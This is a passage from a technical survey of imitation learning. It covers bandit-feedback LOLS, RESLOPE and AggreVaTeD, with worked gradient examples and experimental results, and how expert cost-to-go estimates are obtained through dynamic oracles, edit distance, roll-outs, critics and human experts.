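On the website, the program shows each visitor one page and gets a response to that page only. LOLS tries every action in the same state, which isn't possible here. Chang and colleagues call this setting the structured contextual bandit and adapt LOLS to it.

For most visitors, the program uses a policy drawn at random from those it has learned so far and does not update. With a small probability μ, it explores instead. It rolls in with the current learner to a random step, takes one of the K available actions at random, and rolls out with the reference or the learner as before. It then estimates the cost of each action by importance weighting, as AggreVaTe can, assigning K times the observed loss to the action it tried and 0 to the others.

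The guarantee compares the program with the same mixture of the reference and one-step deviations. If losses lie between 0 and 1, exploring adds at most μ to the average regret. But exploring less often leaves less training data, and the resulting regret is of order KT√(log|Π|/(μN)) after N visitors. Choosing μ to balance the two gives an average regret of order

(KT)^(2/3) × (log(N|Π|)/N)^(1/3) + Tδ_class.

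Halving the first term takes about eight times as many visitors because of the cube root. For tagging with K = 45, T = 25 and a million candidate policies, reducing that term to 0.1 would take nearly 50 billion sentences, ignoring constant factors.

Chang and colleagues did not test this version. Sharaf and Daumé tested it in *Structured Prediction via Learning to Search under Bandit Feedback* (2017), and it made every reference worse. They trained the references for tagging and parsing on tweets and used them on newspaper text. They trained the reference for chunking on only about 2,000 sentences.

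| | Tagging | Parsing | Chunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 47.24 | 44.15 | 74.73 |
| Bandit version of LOLS | 2.29 | 18.55 | 31.76 |
| BLS, best practical exploration method | 89.62 | 57.20 | 90.91 |
| DAgger with full labels | 96.51 | 90.64 | 95.29 |

The problem is the variance of the estimated costs. If the program tries one of 45 tags and the sentence ends up with two mistakes, that tag gets a cost of 90 and all the others get 0. The mistakes might also have come earlier in the sentence and have nothing to do with the tag. Sharaf and Daumé fixed this in their method, BLS, by training regressors to predict the costs of the untried actions. But training the regressors required users to mark each decision as right or wrong, which is much more feedback than a single score for the whole output.

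Daumé, Langford and Sharaf (2018) removed this requirement in *Residual Loss Prediction*. Their method, RESLOPE, learns to divide the total loss among individual decisions. They compare this to working out why you arrived ten minutes late at a coffee shop after trying a new route and stopping to talk to a friend. If the conversation took seven minutes, the new route accounts for the other three.

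In one illustration, a tagger tries an exploratory tag on one word of a five-word sentence and makes two mistakes in total. The predicted costs of its other four decisions are 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, which add up to 1. The remaining loss, 2 − 1 = 1, becomes the training cost of the exploratory tag. RESLOPE passes this cost to a contextual bandit algorithm, which determines how to explore and how to estimate the costs of the untried tags.

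RESLOPE bounds the same weighted sum as LOLS, with the bandit algorithm's average regret on the right-hand side. The stated bound has no term for the limits of the policy class, so it needs an assumption that the class is good enough. For example, if Π contained only one policy and that policy was bad, the bandit algorithm would have no regret, but the learner would still do worse than a good reference.

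The basic version explores at one step per run, while a second version explores at every step and gets T training examples from each run. Its examples are no longer independent, and because it has no separate roll-out, its guarantee covers only local optimality. But it learned much faster, and the main experiments used it.

On three language tasks, RESLOPE learned faster from total losses alone than three standard reinforcement learning methods (Reinforce, PPO and A2C). It reduced the training error by more than 25 per cent in English tagging, about half in English parsing and about 10 per cent in Chinese tagging, but still did much worse than DAgger with full labels. It also learned faster than the other methods in blackjack, a small version of the board game Hex, and a grid-navigation task. It did clearly worse than Reinforce and PPO at balancing a pole on a cart.

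RESLOPE did much worse on all three language tasks when plain importance weighting replaced its cost estimates, which supports Sharaf and Daumé's diagnosis. RESLOPE's best exploration method trains several policies at once and lets them vote, which takes a lot of memory and computation. According to *Residual Loss Prediction*, RESLOPE also has a stability problem when it explores at every step, because the predicted costs change as the learner improves, so the training target for the same action keeps changing.

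## AggreVaTeD: training neural networks by gradient

AggreVaTe trains each new policy on the examples from all rounds so far. This is quick for a small linear classifier, but a large neural network needs many passes over the data, and the dataset keeps growing. Even with only one pass per retraining, 100 rounds of training would process 5,050 rounds' worth of data, compared with 100 if each round used only its own. In *Deeply AggreVaTeD*, Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues (2017) replaced the retraining with one gradient step per round, using only that round's data. Their algorithm, AggreVaTeD (the final D stands for "differentiable"), does not store old runs, and its computation per round stays the same throughout training.

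Ross and Bagnell had already suggested using an incremental no-regret method instead of retraining. Sun and colleagues point out that such a method may not be available for deep networks, because the loss is not convex in the network's parameters, so they differentiate AggreVaTe's loss directly.

### The gradient

The policy π_θ gives each action a probability that changes smoothly with the network's parameters θ. For such a policy, AggreVaTe's loss in round n is

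ℓ_n(θ) = (1/T) Σ_t E[Σ_a π_θ(a|s_t) Q^e(s_t,a)].

The states come from the current policy π_n and the costs from the expert, so neither depends on θ. Only the probabilities do, and the gradient is

∇ℓ_n(θ) = (1/T) Σ_t E[Σ_a ∇π_θ(a|s_t) Q^e(s_t,a)].

Networks usually compute a score for each action and make the action's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The gradient with respect to an action's score is the action's probability times the difference between its cost-to-go and the policy's average cost-to-go. At the bend in the cliff road, suppose the learner steers round with probability 0.6, brakes with probability 0.3 and goes straight on with probability 0.1. Its average cost-to-go is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.3. The table compares the directions in which AggreVaTeD and behaviour cloning with the log loss move the scores.

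| Action | Expert's cost-to-go | Probability | AggreVaTeD | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer round | 0 | 0.6 | +3.18 | +0.4 |
| Brake hard | 1 | 0.3 | +1.29 | −0.3 |
| Go straight on | 50 | 0.1 | −4.47 | −0.1 |

Cloning lowers the score for braking three times as fast as it lowers the score for driving off the cliff, because the learner currently brakes three times as often. AggreVaTeD raises the score for braking, because braking has a lower cost-to-go than the learner's current average.

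When actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints, the sum over actions becomes an integral, and no one can evaluate Q^e for infinitely many actions. Sun and colleagues solve this with importance weighting. They multiply and divide by the current policy's probability, which turns the integral into an average over the actions a_t that the current policy takes:

ℓ_n(θ) = (1/T) Σ_t E[(π_θ(a_t|s_t)/π_n(a_t|s_t)) Q^e(s_t,a_t)].

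The gradient of a probability divided by the probability itself is the gradient of its logarithm. At the current parameters θ_n, the gradient is therefore

∇ℓ_n(θ_n) = (1/T) Σ_t E[∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t) Q^e(s_t,a_t)].

This form needs the cost-to-go of only one action per state.

### A policy gradient with the expert's costs

Policy gradient methods are a standard kind of reinforcement learning. They adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that lowers its own total cost, using the formula

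∇J(π_θ) = Σ_t E[∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t) Q^π(s_t,a_t)].

Apart from the factor 1/T, AggreVaTeD only replaces the learner's cost-to-go, Q^π, with the expert's, Q^e. This matters most early in training, when the learner may fail whatever it does. Its own costs-to-go are then all the same, so the average gradient is zero. The expert's costs-to-go still differ between actions, because the expert can succeed after a good one.

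The replacement also has a drawback, which Cheng, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Policy Learning through Imitation and Reinforcement*, derive from the performance difference lemma. A change in θ affects the lemma's sum of advantages by changing both the learner's actions in the states it visits and which states it visits. AggreVaTeD's gradient includes only the effect of the changed actions. The ordinary policy gradient can ignore the change in visited states without error, because a policy's average advantage with respect to itself is zero in every state.

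Even an arbitrarily small AggreVaTeD step can therefore make the policy worse. In Cheng and Boots's two-step example with θ = 10, where the policy is a single number x and x = 0 is optimal, AggreVaTeD's gradient at x = 1 is −9. A step of size 0.1 moves x to 1.9 and raises the cost from 81 to about 292. The ordinary policy gradient is +162, so following it in small steps would reduce x towards the optimum. At the fork in the two-roads example, too, AggreVaTeD moves the policy towards the narrow road, while the policy gradient moves it towards the wide one.

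Cheng and colleagues show that policy gradient steps keep improving the policy if the steps are small and the estimates are accurate, whereas imitation steps improve it only on average and under stronger assumptions. Their algorithm, LOKI, takes a small random number of imitation steps and then switches to the policy gradient.

### Reducing the noise

Gradient estimates from single actions can be very noisy. Suppose the learner chooses with equal probability between two actions whose costs-to-go are 50 and 51. For a parameter equal to the first action's score minus the second's, ∇log π is ½ for the first action and −½ for the second. Each sample of the gradient is then either 25 or −25.5. The average is −0.25, so gradient descent correctly makes the first action more likely on average, but this average is tiny compared with the samples.

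Subtracting the expert's V^e from the costs fixes this. If the expert takes the first action, V^e is 50, the advantages are 0 and 1, and the samples are 0 and −0.5. Their average is still −0.25, but their standard deviation falls from 25.25 to 0.25. Without the subtraction, the learner would need about 10,000 times as many samples for the same accuracy.

Any baseline b(s) that does not depend on the action leaves the average gradient estimate unchanged, because the action probabilities add up to 1 and their gradients therefore add up to zero. When V^e is not available, Sun and colleagues fit a linear function of the state to the expert's roll-outs and use it as the baseline. The formula that sums over every action doesn't benefit from a baseline, because the subtracted terms cancel exactly within each state.

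### From exponentiated updates to the natural gradient

Sun and colleagues also derive a second version of AggreVaTeD from a no-regret method that works on probabilities directly. In each state, the method minimises the expected cost-to-go plus a penalty for moving away from the current policy:

Σ_a π(a|s) Q^e(s,a) + (1/η) KL(π‖π_n).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and η sets the step size. The solution multiplies each probability by an exponential factor and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

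π_{n+1}(a|s) ∝ π_n(a|s) exp(−ηQ^e(s,a)).

For example, take a state with two actions and η = 0.5:

| | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's cost-to-go | 2 | 4 |
| Current probability | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Factor exp(−0.5 × cost) | 0.368 | 0.135 |
| Product | 0.147 | 0.081 |
| New probability | 0.644 | 0.356 |

The expected cost-to-go falls from 3.2 to about 2.71. A second update with the same costs would raise the first action's probability to 0.83. The update depends only on the difference between the costs, since adding a constant to both would multiply both products by the same number.

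*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* presents AggreVaTe itself in this form, with a weight for each complete policy in Π instead of for each action. Neither version can run directly on a neural network, whose parameters affect the probabilities in many states at once. Sun and colleagues therefore approximate the penalised problem in three steps. They replace the loss by its linear approximation around θ_n, swap the two policies in the KL term, and replace that term by a quadratic function of the change in θ. The result is the natural gradient update,

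θ_{n+1} = θ_n − η I(θ_n)^{−1} ∇ℓ_n(θ_n),

where the Fisher information matrix I(θ_n) describes how strongly a change in each parameter affects the policy's action probabilities.

In the two-action example, suppose the only parameter is the difference between the scores. If p is the first action's probability, the gradient is p(1 − p)(2 − 4) and the Fisher information is p(1 − p). Dividing the gradient by the Fisher information gives −2, so the natural gradient step raises the parameter by 0.5 × 2 = 1 and produces exactly the new probabilities in the table. An ordinary gradient step with the same step size raises it by only 0.24. At p = 0.01, the ordinary step shrinks to about 0.01, while the natural step is still 1. The natural gradient can therefore correct a policy much faster when the better action has almost no probability.

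For a network with a million parameters, the Fisher matrix has a trillion entries. Sun and colleagues avoid building it by storing one gradient vector for each run in the round, so 50 runs require 50 million numbers. They then solve for the update with the conjugate gradient method, an iterative procedure that needs only products with these vectors.

### Comparison with reinforcement learning

Sun and colleagues measure learning speed by the total extra cost of the N policies that training produces,

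R_N = Σ_n (J(π_n) − J(e)),

and they assume that the expert is optimal. They also call this quantity regret, but here the comparison is with the expert, not with the best policy in hindsight.

The paper's clearest example is a binary tree in which each run starts at the root and goes left or right until it reaches a leaf. Only the leaves have costs, and each leaf's cost is drawn from its own distribution. With ten levels, the tree has S = 1,023 states, of which 512 are leaves. Each run gives a reinforcement learner information about only one leaf, so its task is equivalent to a bandit problem with 512 options. A known lower bound for such problems implies that, for some choice of leaf costs, any reinforcement learner has an expected regret of at least order √(SN) over N runs.

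With exact values of Q^e, the learner can compare the best leaf on the left with the best leaf on the right. One comparison at the root rules out 256 leaves, the next rules out 128, and nine comparisons reduce the 512 leaves to one. AggreVaTe updates its policy only between runs. After the first run it takes the correct branch at the root, so the second run passes through the correct state on the next level, and so on. After at most nine runs it follows the best path. If costs lie between 0 and 1, its regret never exceeds 9, and in general its regret is O(ln S). Over 10,000 runs, the lower bound on regret for reinforcement learning is about 3,200, ignoring constant factors.

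The gap is so large because the oracle has already done the search. A learner that could consult the oracle before each turn would reach the best leaf on its first run. The theorem leaves out the work of producing the oracle's values.

If the oracle returns noisy but unbiased estimates, the learner can't safely discard half the tree after one comparison. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of AggreVaTeD with exponentiated updates is then at most of order

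ln(S)(√(ln(S)N) + √(ln(2/δ)N)).

This grows much more slowly with S than √(SN), but the advantage appears only in large trees. Again ignoring constants, both expressions are about 32√N when S = 1,023 and δ = 0.05. With 20 levels and about a million states, they are 78√N for imitation and 1,024√N for reinforcement learning.

For general tasks with S states and A actions, Sun and colleagues consider policies that store separate probabilities for each state and step. With noisy estimates, the regret is at most

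O(T Q_max √(S ln(A) N)),

where Q_max is the expert's highest cost-to-go. They also prove that, for some tasks with a single step, every imitation method with noisy estimates has a regret of at least order √(S ln(A) N). The dependence on S, A and N is therefore the best possible, but this lower bound does not settle how regret must grow with T.

"Deeply AggreVaTeD" compares its upper bound with a 2010 bound for a reinforcement learning algorithm, which is of order TS√(TAN) up to logarithmic factors. The reinforcement learning bound is larger by a factor of roughly √(TAS), or about 630 for T = 100, A = 4 and S = 1,000. This is weaker evidence than the tree example, because an upper bound for one algorithm does not show the best that reinforcement learning can achieve, and later algorithms have better bounds.

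The factor also holds only if Q_max does not grow with T. Sun and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that an expert whose Q_max is proportional to T is no better than a random policy. But Q_max includes the cost after the worst possible action. On the cliff road, Q_max is at least 50 with 50 steps left, even though the expert drives perfectly.

None of these results covers a suboptimal expert. In the tree, if the expert would choose a poor leaf on the left, the whole left half looks bad. A learner that relies on the expert's costs may then discard that half even if it contains the best leaf.

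### The 2017 experiments

The first experiments used simulated control tasks. In CartPole the learner moves a cart to balance a pole, and in Acrobot it swings up a two-link pendulum. Hopper and Walker are robots with one and two legs. The experts were trained by reinforcement learning. For CartPole and Acrobot, a deep Q-network, which estimates costs-to-go, supplied Q^e. For Hopper and Walker, Sun and colleagues estimated each Q^e from a single roll-out of the expert.

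| Task | Best AggreVaTeD policy compared with the expert |
|---|---|
| CartPole | 25 per cent better |
| Acrobot | 5.8 per cent better |
| Acrobot, learner sees only the positions of the links | 92 per cent of the expert's performance |
| Walker, without a baseline | 5.4 per cent better |
| Walker, with a linear baseline | 13.7 per cent better |
| Hopper | 97 per cent of the expert's performance |

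The first Walker result is from the preprint and the second from the final paper. In Acrobot, a randomly initialised network almost never earned any reward within the 200 steps of a run, and the two reinforcement learning methods failed to improve at all in 6 of 10 trials. AggreVaTeD did not have this problem, because the expert could reach the reward from the states the learner visited.

These results show the best policy found so far, so the learning curves can't go down even if the latest policy gets worse. Choosing the best of many noisy measurements can also make performance look better than it is. The curves count training rounds and leave out the expert's roll-outs and training. Sun and colleagues expected reinforcement learning to catch up eventually on Walker and Hopper.

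The last experiment was parsing handwritten algebra. The learner takes images of the symbols and builds a tree that links them. Its score is the fraction of symbols linked to the correct parent. The data were 400 sets of equations, with 80 per cent used for training. Sun and colleagues tested a plain network and an LSTM, which has a memory of earlier inputs. The scores below are for the ordinary gradient.

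| Training method | LSTM | Plain network |
|---|---|---|
| AggreVaTeD | 0.924 | 0.851 |
| Supervised learning, then reinforcement learning | 0.826 | 0.386 |
| Supervised learning on the expert's runs | 0.813 | 0.325 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 0.256 | 0.227 |

According to a short version of the paper, random policies scored about 0.15 and the expert, which could see the correct trees, scored about 0.95. On the test data, the natural gradient scored 0.915 with the LSTM and 0.800 with the plain network, slightly worse than the ordinary gradient.

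DAgger scored 0.832, but this figure came from an earlier study that used a kernel support vector machine instead of a neural network. AggreVaTeD's best score was 0.092 higher, a difference that reflects the change of model as well as the training method. Without the LSTM's memory, AggreVaTeD's lead was only 0.019. Sun and colleagues report a spread of ±0.10 for their own scores, which is larger than either difference. The comparison with supervised learning is more convincing for the plain network, where both methods used the same model and AggreVaTeD scored 0.851 against supervised learning's 0.325.

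The theorems do not explain these successes because they assume a loss that is convex in the quantities the learner adjusts. This holds for a table of probabilities but not for a network's parameters. For networks, Sun and colleagues claim only convergence to a local optimum. The gradient ignores how changes in the policy affect which states it visits, so this point may not be a local optimum of the learner's actual cost.

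### Later tests

A year later, Shankar, Muelling and colleagues (2018) compared AggreVaTeD with DAgger on a different task and got the opposite result. In *Learning Neural Parsers with Deterministic Differentiable Imitation Learning*, they trained a network to divide images of objects into rectangles for a painting robot. The expert was a search algorithm that could see which pixels belonged to the object. On test images, DAgger labelled 84.03 per cent of pixels correctly, AggreVaTeD 81.07 per cent and behaviour cloning 75.10 per cent. Two reinforcement learning methods scored about 50 per cent.

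Their variant, DRAG, scored 86.86 per cent. It chooses the position of each cut deterministically instead of sampling it. A second network learns to predict the expert's cost-to-go, and the slope of that prediction with respect to the position shows which way to move the cut. Shankar and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the deterministic cuts, because adding a similar second network to ordinary AggreVaTeD raised its score only to 81.31 per cent.

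Later work has mostly used AggreVaTeD as a baseline, although researchers have also adapted it to language models. In *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (2020), AggreVaTeD improved faster than a standard policy gradient method, but the paper's new algorithm, MAMBA, clearly beat both, even with a single expert. *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (2023) again used AggreVaTeD as the baseline for learning from one expert.

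In a 2026 paper, Viano and colleagues compared their value-based method, OVI, with DAgger and behavioral cloning on simulated control tasks, using progressively smaller networks for the learner. OVI had the largest advantage when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. This supports the idea that a small network can benefit from learning how valuable each action is instead of copying the expert's actions.

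*Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added an imitation term to PPO, a policy gradient method, and varied its weight on six simulated tasks. With a weight of 0 or 0.01, the learner earned almost no reward on three humanoid robot tasks. With a weight of 1, it did worse on those tasks than with a moderate weight, and it stayed close to the expert's level on a task where a finger spins an object. The weight made little difference on the other two tasks.

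## Where cost-to-go estimates come from and what they cost

The theorems for AggreVaTe and AggreVaTeD assume the expert's cost-to-go is known. In practice, a program has to calculate it, measure it with roll-outs or predict it with a trained model, or a person has to supply it. A single estimate can require as little as a table lookup or as much as a complete run of the task.

### Exact calculation from labels

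If the loss is the number of wrong tags (the Hamming loss), the calculation is trivial because the cost is 0 for the correct tag and 1 for any other.

Parsing is harder, because one wrong decision can put several correct links out of reach. *A Dynamic Oracle for Arc-Eager Dependency Parsing* (Goldberg and Nivre, 2012) showed how to count these lost links for a common type of parser. The parser keeps a stack of words it is still working on and a queue of words it has not yet read. It can link the top word on the stack to the next word in the queue (in either direction), move the next word onto the stack, or remove a finished word from the stack. It cannot link two words that are both on the stack.

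In "He wrote her a letter.", the verb "wrote" is the parent of "He", "her", "letter" and the full stop, and "letter" is the parent of "a". Suppose the parser moves "her" onto the stack without linking it to "wrote". That link is lost for good, so the final tree will have at least one error. Two moves later, the parser has correctly linked "a" to "letter". The stack now holds "wrote" and "her", the next word is "letter", and three moves are legal:

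| Move | Correct links it rules out | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Make "letter" the parent of "her" | None | 0 |
| Make "her" the parent of "letter" | "wrote" to "letter" | 1 |
| Move "letter" onto the stack without a link | "wrote" to "letter" | 1 |

The best move adds a wrong link, but it does no further harm because "her" has already lost its correct parent. It also clears "her" out of the way so that the parser can link "wrote" to "letter". Earlier training programs used a static oracle, a set of rules that is reliable only until the parser makes a mistake. Here the static oracle chooses the last move in the table, then makes a similar mistake with the full stop, so the result lacks three correct links instead of one.

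A dynamic oracle gives a parser the best moves in every state. The cost of a move is the number of correct links that the move makes impossible. This cost equals the advantage Q^e − V^e for an expert that always finishes as well as possible. The oracle computes it by counting links, without roll-outs.

Counting links one by one works only if a parser that can make each link separately can also make them all together. Goldberg and Nivre (2013), in *Training Deterministic Parsers with Non-Deterministic Oracles*, call this property arc decomposition. They proved it for three types of parser, for trees without crossing links. They also corrected two of the 2012 formulas, which could count the same lost link twice. The arc-standard parser lacks the property. If its stack holds the words a, b and c, it can still make c the parent of b, or b the parent of a, but not both. Goldberg, Sartorio and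 Satta (2014), in *A tabular method for dynamic oracles in transition-based parsing*, later found an oracle for this parser too.

On English newspaper text, a parser trained with the static oracle linked 89.88 per cent of words to the correct parent. Accuracy rose to 90.18 per cent when training accepted any zero-cost move as correct, and to 90.96 when the parser also followed its own mistakes during training. Most of the gain therefore came from training on the states those mistakes led to. Training used the costs only to separate zero-cost moves from the rest, so it was closer to DAgger with several correct labels than to AggreVaTe. In preliminary tests, Goldberg and Nivre found that using the size of the costs improved one family of learning algorithms, but a simpler algorithm that ignored size still did better.

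In *Learning to Search for Dependencies*, Chang, He and colleagues (2015) trained a parser on the costs, using the dynamic oracle to finish each roll-out. Averaged over ten languages, their parser got 81.34 per cent of links right, including their labels, compared with 80.33 per cent for Goldberg and Nivre's. But it also used a small neural network instead of a linear model, so the costs may not explain the difference.

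### Edit distance

Speech recognition systems can transcribe speech one letter at a time. A common measure of their error is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. *Optimal Completion Distillation for Sequence Learning* (Sabour, Chan and Norouzi, 2018) calculates the cost-to-go of every possible next letter from a standard edit-distance table.

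In one of the paper's examples, the correct word is SUNDAY and the learner has begun to write SATURDAY. Each row below shows the distance from what the learner has written so far to each prefix of SUNDAY.

| Written so far | (nothing) | S | SU | SUN | SUND | SUNDA | SUNDAY | Best next letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | S |
| S | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | U |
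| SA | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | U, N |
| SAT | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | U, N, D |

Each entry is the smallest of three numbers: the entry above plus 1, the entry to the left plus 1, and the entry diagonally up and to the left, plus 1 if the last letters of the two prefixes differ. For SA and SU, the three numbers are 2, 2 and 1, so the entry is 1.

The lowest number in a row is the best final distance still possible. After SA it is 1, and it appears under S and SU. The learner can treat the A as an extra letter and continue with UNDAY, or treat it as a misspelt U and continue with NDAY. Either way it ends one edit from the correct word. The final costs after SA are therefore:

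- 1 for U or N
- 2 for any other letter, because the learner can still continue perfectly afterwards
- 4 for stopping, which is the last entry in the row.

The method assigns a cost of 2 to stopping as well, which is too low. This doesn't affect the published results, because training used only the best next symbols and gave each of them an equal target probability.

The main test used recordings of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*. The table compares ways of choosing the target letter.

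| Training states | Target | Wrong words, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct text | Next correct letter (behaviour cloning) | 10.6 |
| Learner's own text | Letter at the same position in the correct text | 35.6 |
| Learner's own text | One best next letter | 10.2 or 12.7, depending on how ties are broken |
| Learner's own text | All best next letters | 9.3 |

Training on the learner's own text made results much worse when the targets ignored what the learner had written, because one extra letter misaligns every later target. The calculation fixes this, and including all the best letters helps further. On LibriSpeech, a larger collection of read audiobooks, the method reduced the word error rate from 5.7 to 4.5 per cent on clear recordings and from 15.4 to 13.3 per cent on harder ones. In 2018 these were the best published results for systems of this kind without a separate language model.

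A training step took at most 20 per cent longer than in cloning, mainly because the learner had to generate its own text. Roll-outs would have been far slower. The LibriSpeech system chose from 10,000 letters, words and word fragments, so trying each one at 50 positions would take 500,000 roll-outs for one sentence.

Exact calculation has no noise, but it works only when the loss has a suitable structure. No such table gives the best completion of a summary scored with Rouge, so Daumé and colleagues had to use an approximate search. The calculation also assumes that a perfect policy finishes the output, so it has the same weakness as AggreVaTe in the two-roads example.

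### Roll-outs of the expert

Roll-outs work for any loss that the program can measure. If both the expert and the task are deterministic, one roll-out gives the exact cost-to-go. Otherwise it gives an unbiased estimate, which is right on average but may be far off in any single case.

The noise matters most when two actions are nearly equal. Suppose their costs-to-go are 10 and 11, and the total cost of a single roll-out has a standard deviation of 5. Estimating the difference with a standard error of 0.5 takes 200 independent roll-outs of each action. If the true difference were 10, two of each would be enough. Training doesn't require this accuracy in every state, because the learner averages over many similar states. This averaging helps little in rare states.

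To compare actions in the same state, the learner must also be able to restore that state. A learner that can't, such as one driving on a real road, can only compare an action it tried at one bend with a different action it tried at a similar bend.

### Learned critics

A critic is a model, usually a neural network, that predicts the cost-to-go. Training it requires roll-outs or other recorded experience, but each prediction afterwards takes only one pass through the network. Two of the AggreVaTeD experiments used deep Q-networks as critics to supply Q^e. These networks learn by bootstrapping, which means the training target for a state is the immediate cost plus the network's own prediction for the next state. An error in a late state can therefore spread to earlier ones.

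Critics' estimates have little random noise, but they can be biased, and repeating a query doesn't remove bias. Suppose two actions have true costs of 10 and 11. If a critic overestimates the first by 0.6 and underestimates the second by 0.6, its estimates are 10.6 and 10.4, so it ranks the worse action first every time. Errors that don't change the ranking mostly do no harm.

The bias is likely to be largest where the critic has the least training data. A critic trained only on the expert's runs has no data from the states that follow a learner's mistakes, but AggreVaTe queries it in those states. *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, which the next section covers, reduces the effect of such errors by looking several steps ahead.

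### Human experts

A person can usually say which action to take, which is all DAgger needs, but providing costs-to-go is much harder. Ross and Bagnell allow the expert either to finish the run or to estimate the cost-to-go directly.

Finishing runs takes a person much longer than labeling actions. If completing the task takes 30 seconds, 10,000 cost-to-go estimates take 83 hours, not counting the time the learner needs to reach each state, while 10,000 action labels at two seconds each take less than six hours. Many of the states will also be ones the person would never have entered, such as a car sliding sideways, and some are dangerous on real equipment.

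Asking an expert to state the cost-to-go directly is quicker but less reliable. A driver knows that going off a cliff is much worse than braking, but probably can't say whether braking will cost 1 or 1.5 by the end of the journey. It is more realistic to ask for coarse penalties for a few obvious disasters.

### Counting the queries

Consider a task with 20 steps and three possible actions at each step.

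| Method | What the learner gets | Actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger, one run | 20 action labels | 20 |
| AggreVaTe, basic form, one run | 1 cost | 20 |
| LOLS, one training example | 60 costs | 650 |

In basic AggreVaTe, the expert controls an average of 9.5 steps after the action being tested. The steps before that action only serve to reach the state where it is tested.

LOLS tries all three actions at each of the 20 steps, which makes 60 roll-outs. An action at step 1 leaves 19 more steps, one at step 2 leaves 18, and so on down to 0, for a sum of 190. With three actions tried per step, the roll-outs contain 3 × 190 = 570 further actions. The 60 actions being tested and the 20 in the roll-in bring the total to 650. If the program can't restore a state and has to start every run from the beginning, the total is 60 × 20 = 1,200 actions.

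AggreVaTe can also work this way. Slides on the ICML website describe a version that tries every action at every step and lets the expert finish. It takes the same 60 roll-outs. Each cost-to-go estimate takes about 11 actions, instead of 20 in the basic form, because all the roll-outs share one roll-in.

With K possible actions at each of T steps, the roll-outs contain K × T(T − 1)/2 further actions, so doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the work. For a 25-word sentence with 45 possible tags, the roll-outs contain 13,500 tagging decisions, whereas DAgger needs 25 labels.

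### Shortcuts

In *A Credit Assignment Compiler for Joint Prediction*, Chang, He and colleagues (2014) gave Vowpal Wabbit, an open-source machine learning toolkit, several ways of reducing this work. The developer writes an ordinary program that builds the output and calls one function for each decision and another to report the loss. The toolkit runs this program many times during training.

The toolkit stores the decisions from the roll-in. To test an action at step 8, for example, it runs the program again, replays the stored decisions for steps 1 to 7 without calling the classifier again, and then supplies the new action. The developer doesn't have to write code for restoring states.

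**Stored predictions.** The developer can declare which earlier decisions each prediction depends on. If those decisions match the ones in an earlier roll-out, the toolkit reuses the prediction. When a tagger's predictions depend on no earlier decision except the previous tag, a 20-word sentence with three possible tags has at most 60 different predictions, however many roll-outs there are. Stored predictions go out of date when the classifier changes, so reusing them is safe only if each update is small.

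If earlier decisions affect later losses only through later choices, the program can report the loss incrementally, and a roll-out can stop after a few steps. A two-step limit reduces the number of further actions in the example from 570 to 111.

Storing predictions and shortening roll-outs together make the training time for tagging grow in proportion to KT instead of KT². In a part-of-speech tagging test with LOLS, stored predictions cut the training time from 3,739 seconds to 1,142, and limiting roll-outs to two steps cut it further to 1,038. For finding names, which uses 9 labels instead of 45, the times were 96, 75 and 69 seconds. Accuracy hardly changed, although there was weak evidence that the two-step limit slightly reduced it for names.

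Short roll-outs can miss many of the errors that a single mistake causes. Suppose the correct tags of a 20-word sentence alternate between N and V, and a learner that always switches from its previous tag gets the first one wrong. It will get all 20 wrong, but a two-step roll-out counts only the first error and the two after it.

When a formula gives the cost of each action, as a dynamic oracle does in parsing, the program can pass the costs straight to the classifier without roll-outs. Debian's manual page for the toolkit lists "none" among the roll-out settings.

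Vowpal Wabbit's source code also has a setting for training on a random subset of time steps. Testing five of the 20 steps takes 15 roll-outs instead of 60 and reduces the number of further actions to about 143 on average.

When every estimate takes a whole run, as on a real robot, most of these shortcuts are unavailable. Ross and Bagnell's suggestion to start with DAgger helps most here. If 1,000 runs of the 20-step task are possible, using 900 for DAgger gives 18,000 action labels, and the remaining 100 give 100 cost-to-go estimates for refining the policy. Using all 1,000 for AggreVaTe would give only 1,000 estimates.

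### What each method requires

The table covers the methods in their usual forms. A good critic can replace the roll-outs, which removes the need to restore states or have the expert finish the task.

| Method | Restoring earlier states | Measurable cost | Expert that can act anywhere | Data to store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | No | No | No, recorded runs are enough | The expert's runs |
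| DAgger | No | No | Yes, but only to name an action | Labels from all rounds |
| SEARN | Yes | Yes | Yes, it shares control with the learner | Current round's examples and all classifiers |
| AggreVaTe, one action per run | No | Yes | Yes, it must finish the task | Costs from all rounds |
| AggreVaTe, every action | Yes | Yes | Yes, it must finish the task | Costs from all rounds |
| AggreVaTeD | Only to compare several actions in one state | Yes | Yes, it must finish the task | Current round's runs |
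| LOLS | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a share β of the roll-outs | Current example's costs; all policies if the average policy is used |
| Optimal Completion Distillation | No | Yes, edit distance | No, a calculation replaces it | The correct texts |

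## Imperfect estimates: looking several steps ahead

AggreVaTe and AggreVaTeD favour the action with the lowest estimated cost-to-go. The estimate can be wrong because the expert is poor, a critic mispredicts the expert's costs, or both. Let V* be an optimal policy's cost-to-go, V̂ the learner's estimate, and ε the largest difference between them in any state. If the expert's cost-to-go is up to 5 above the optimum and the critic's estimate of the expert's cost-to-go is off by up to 1, ε can be as high as 6.

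The learner can rely less on the estimate by counting real costs for several steps before using it. Most of the theory covers tasks with no fixed end, where a factor γ discounts later costs, as in conservative policy iteration.

### How errors mislead a one-step learner

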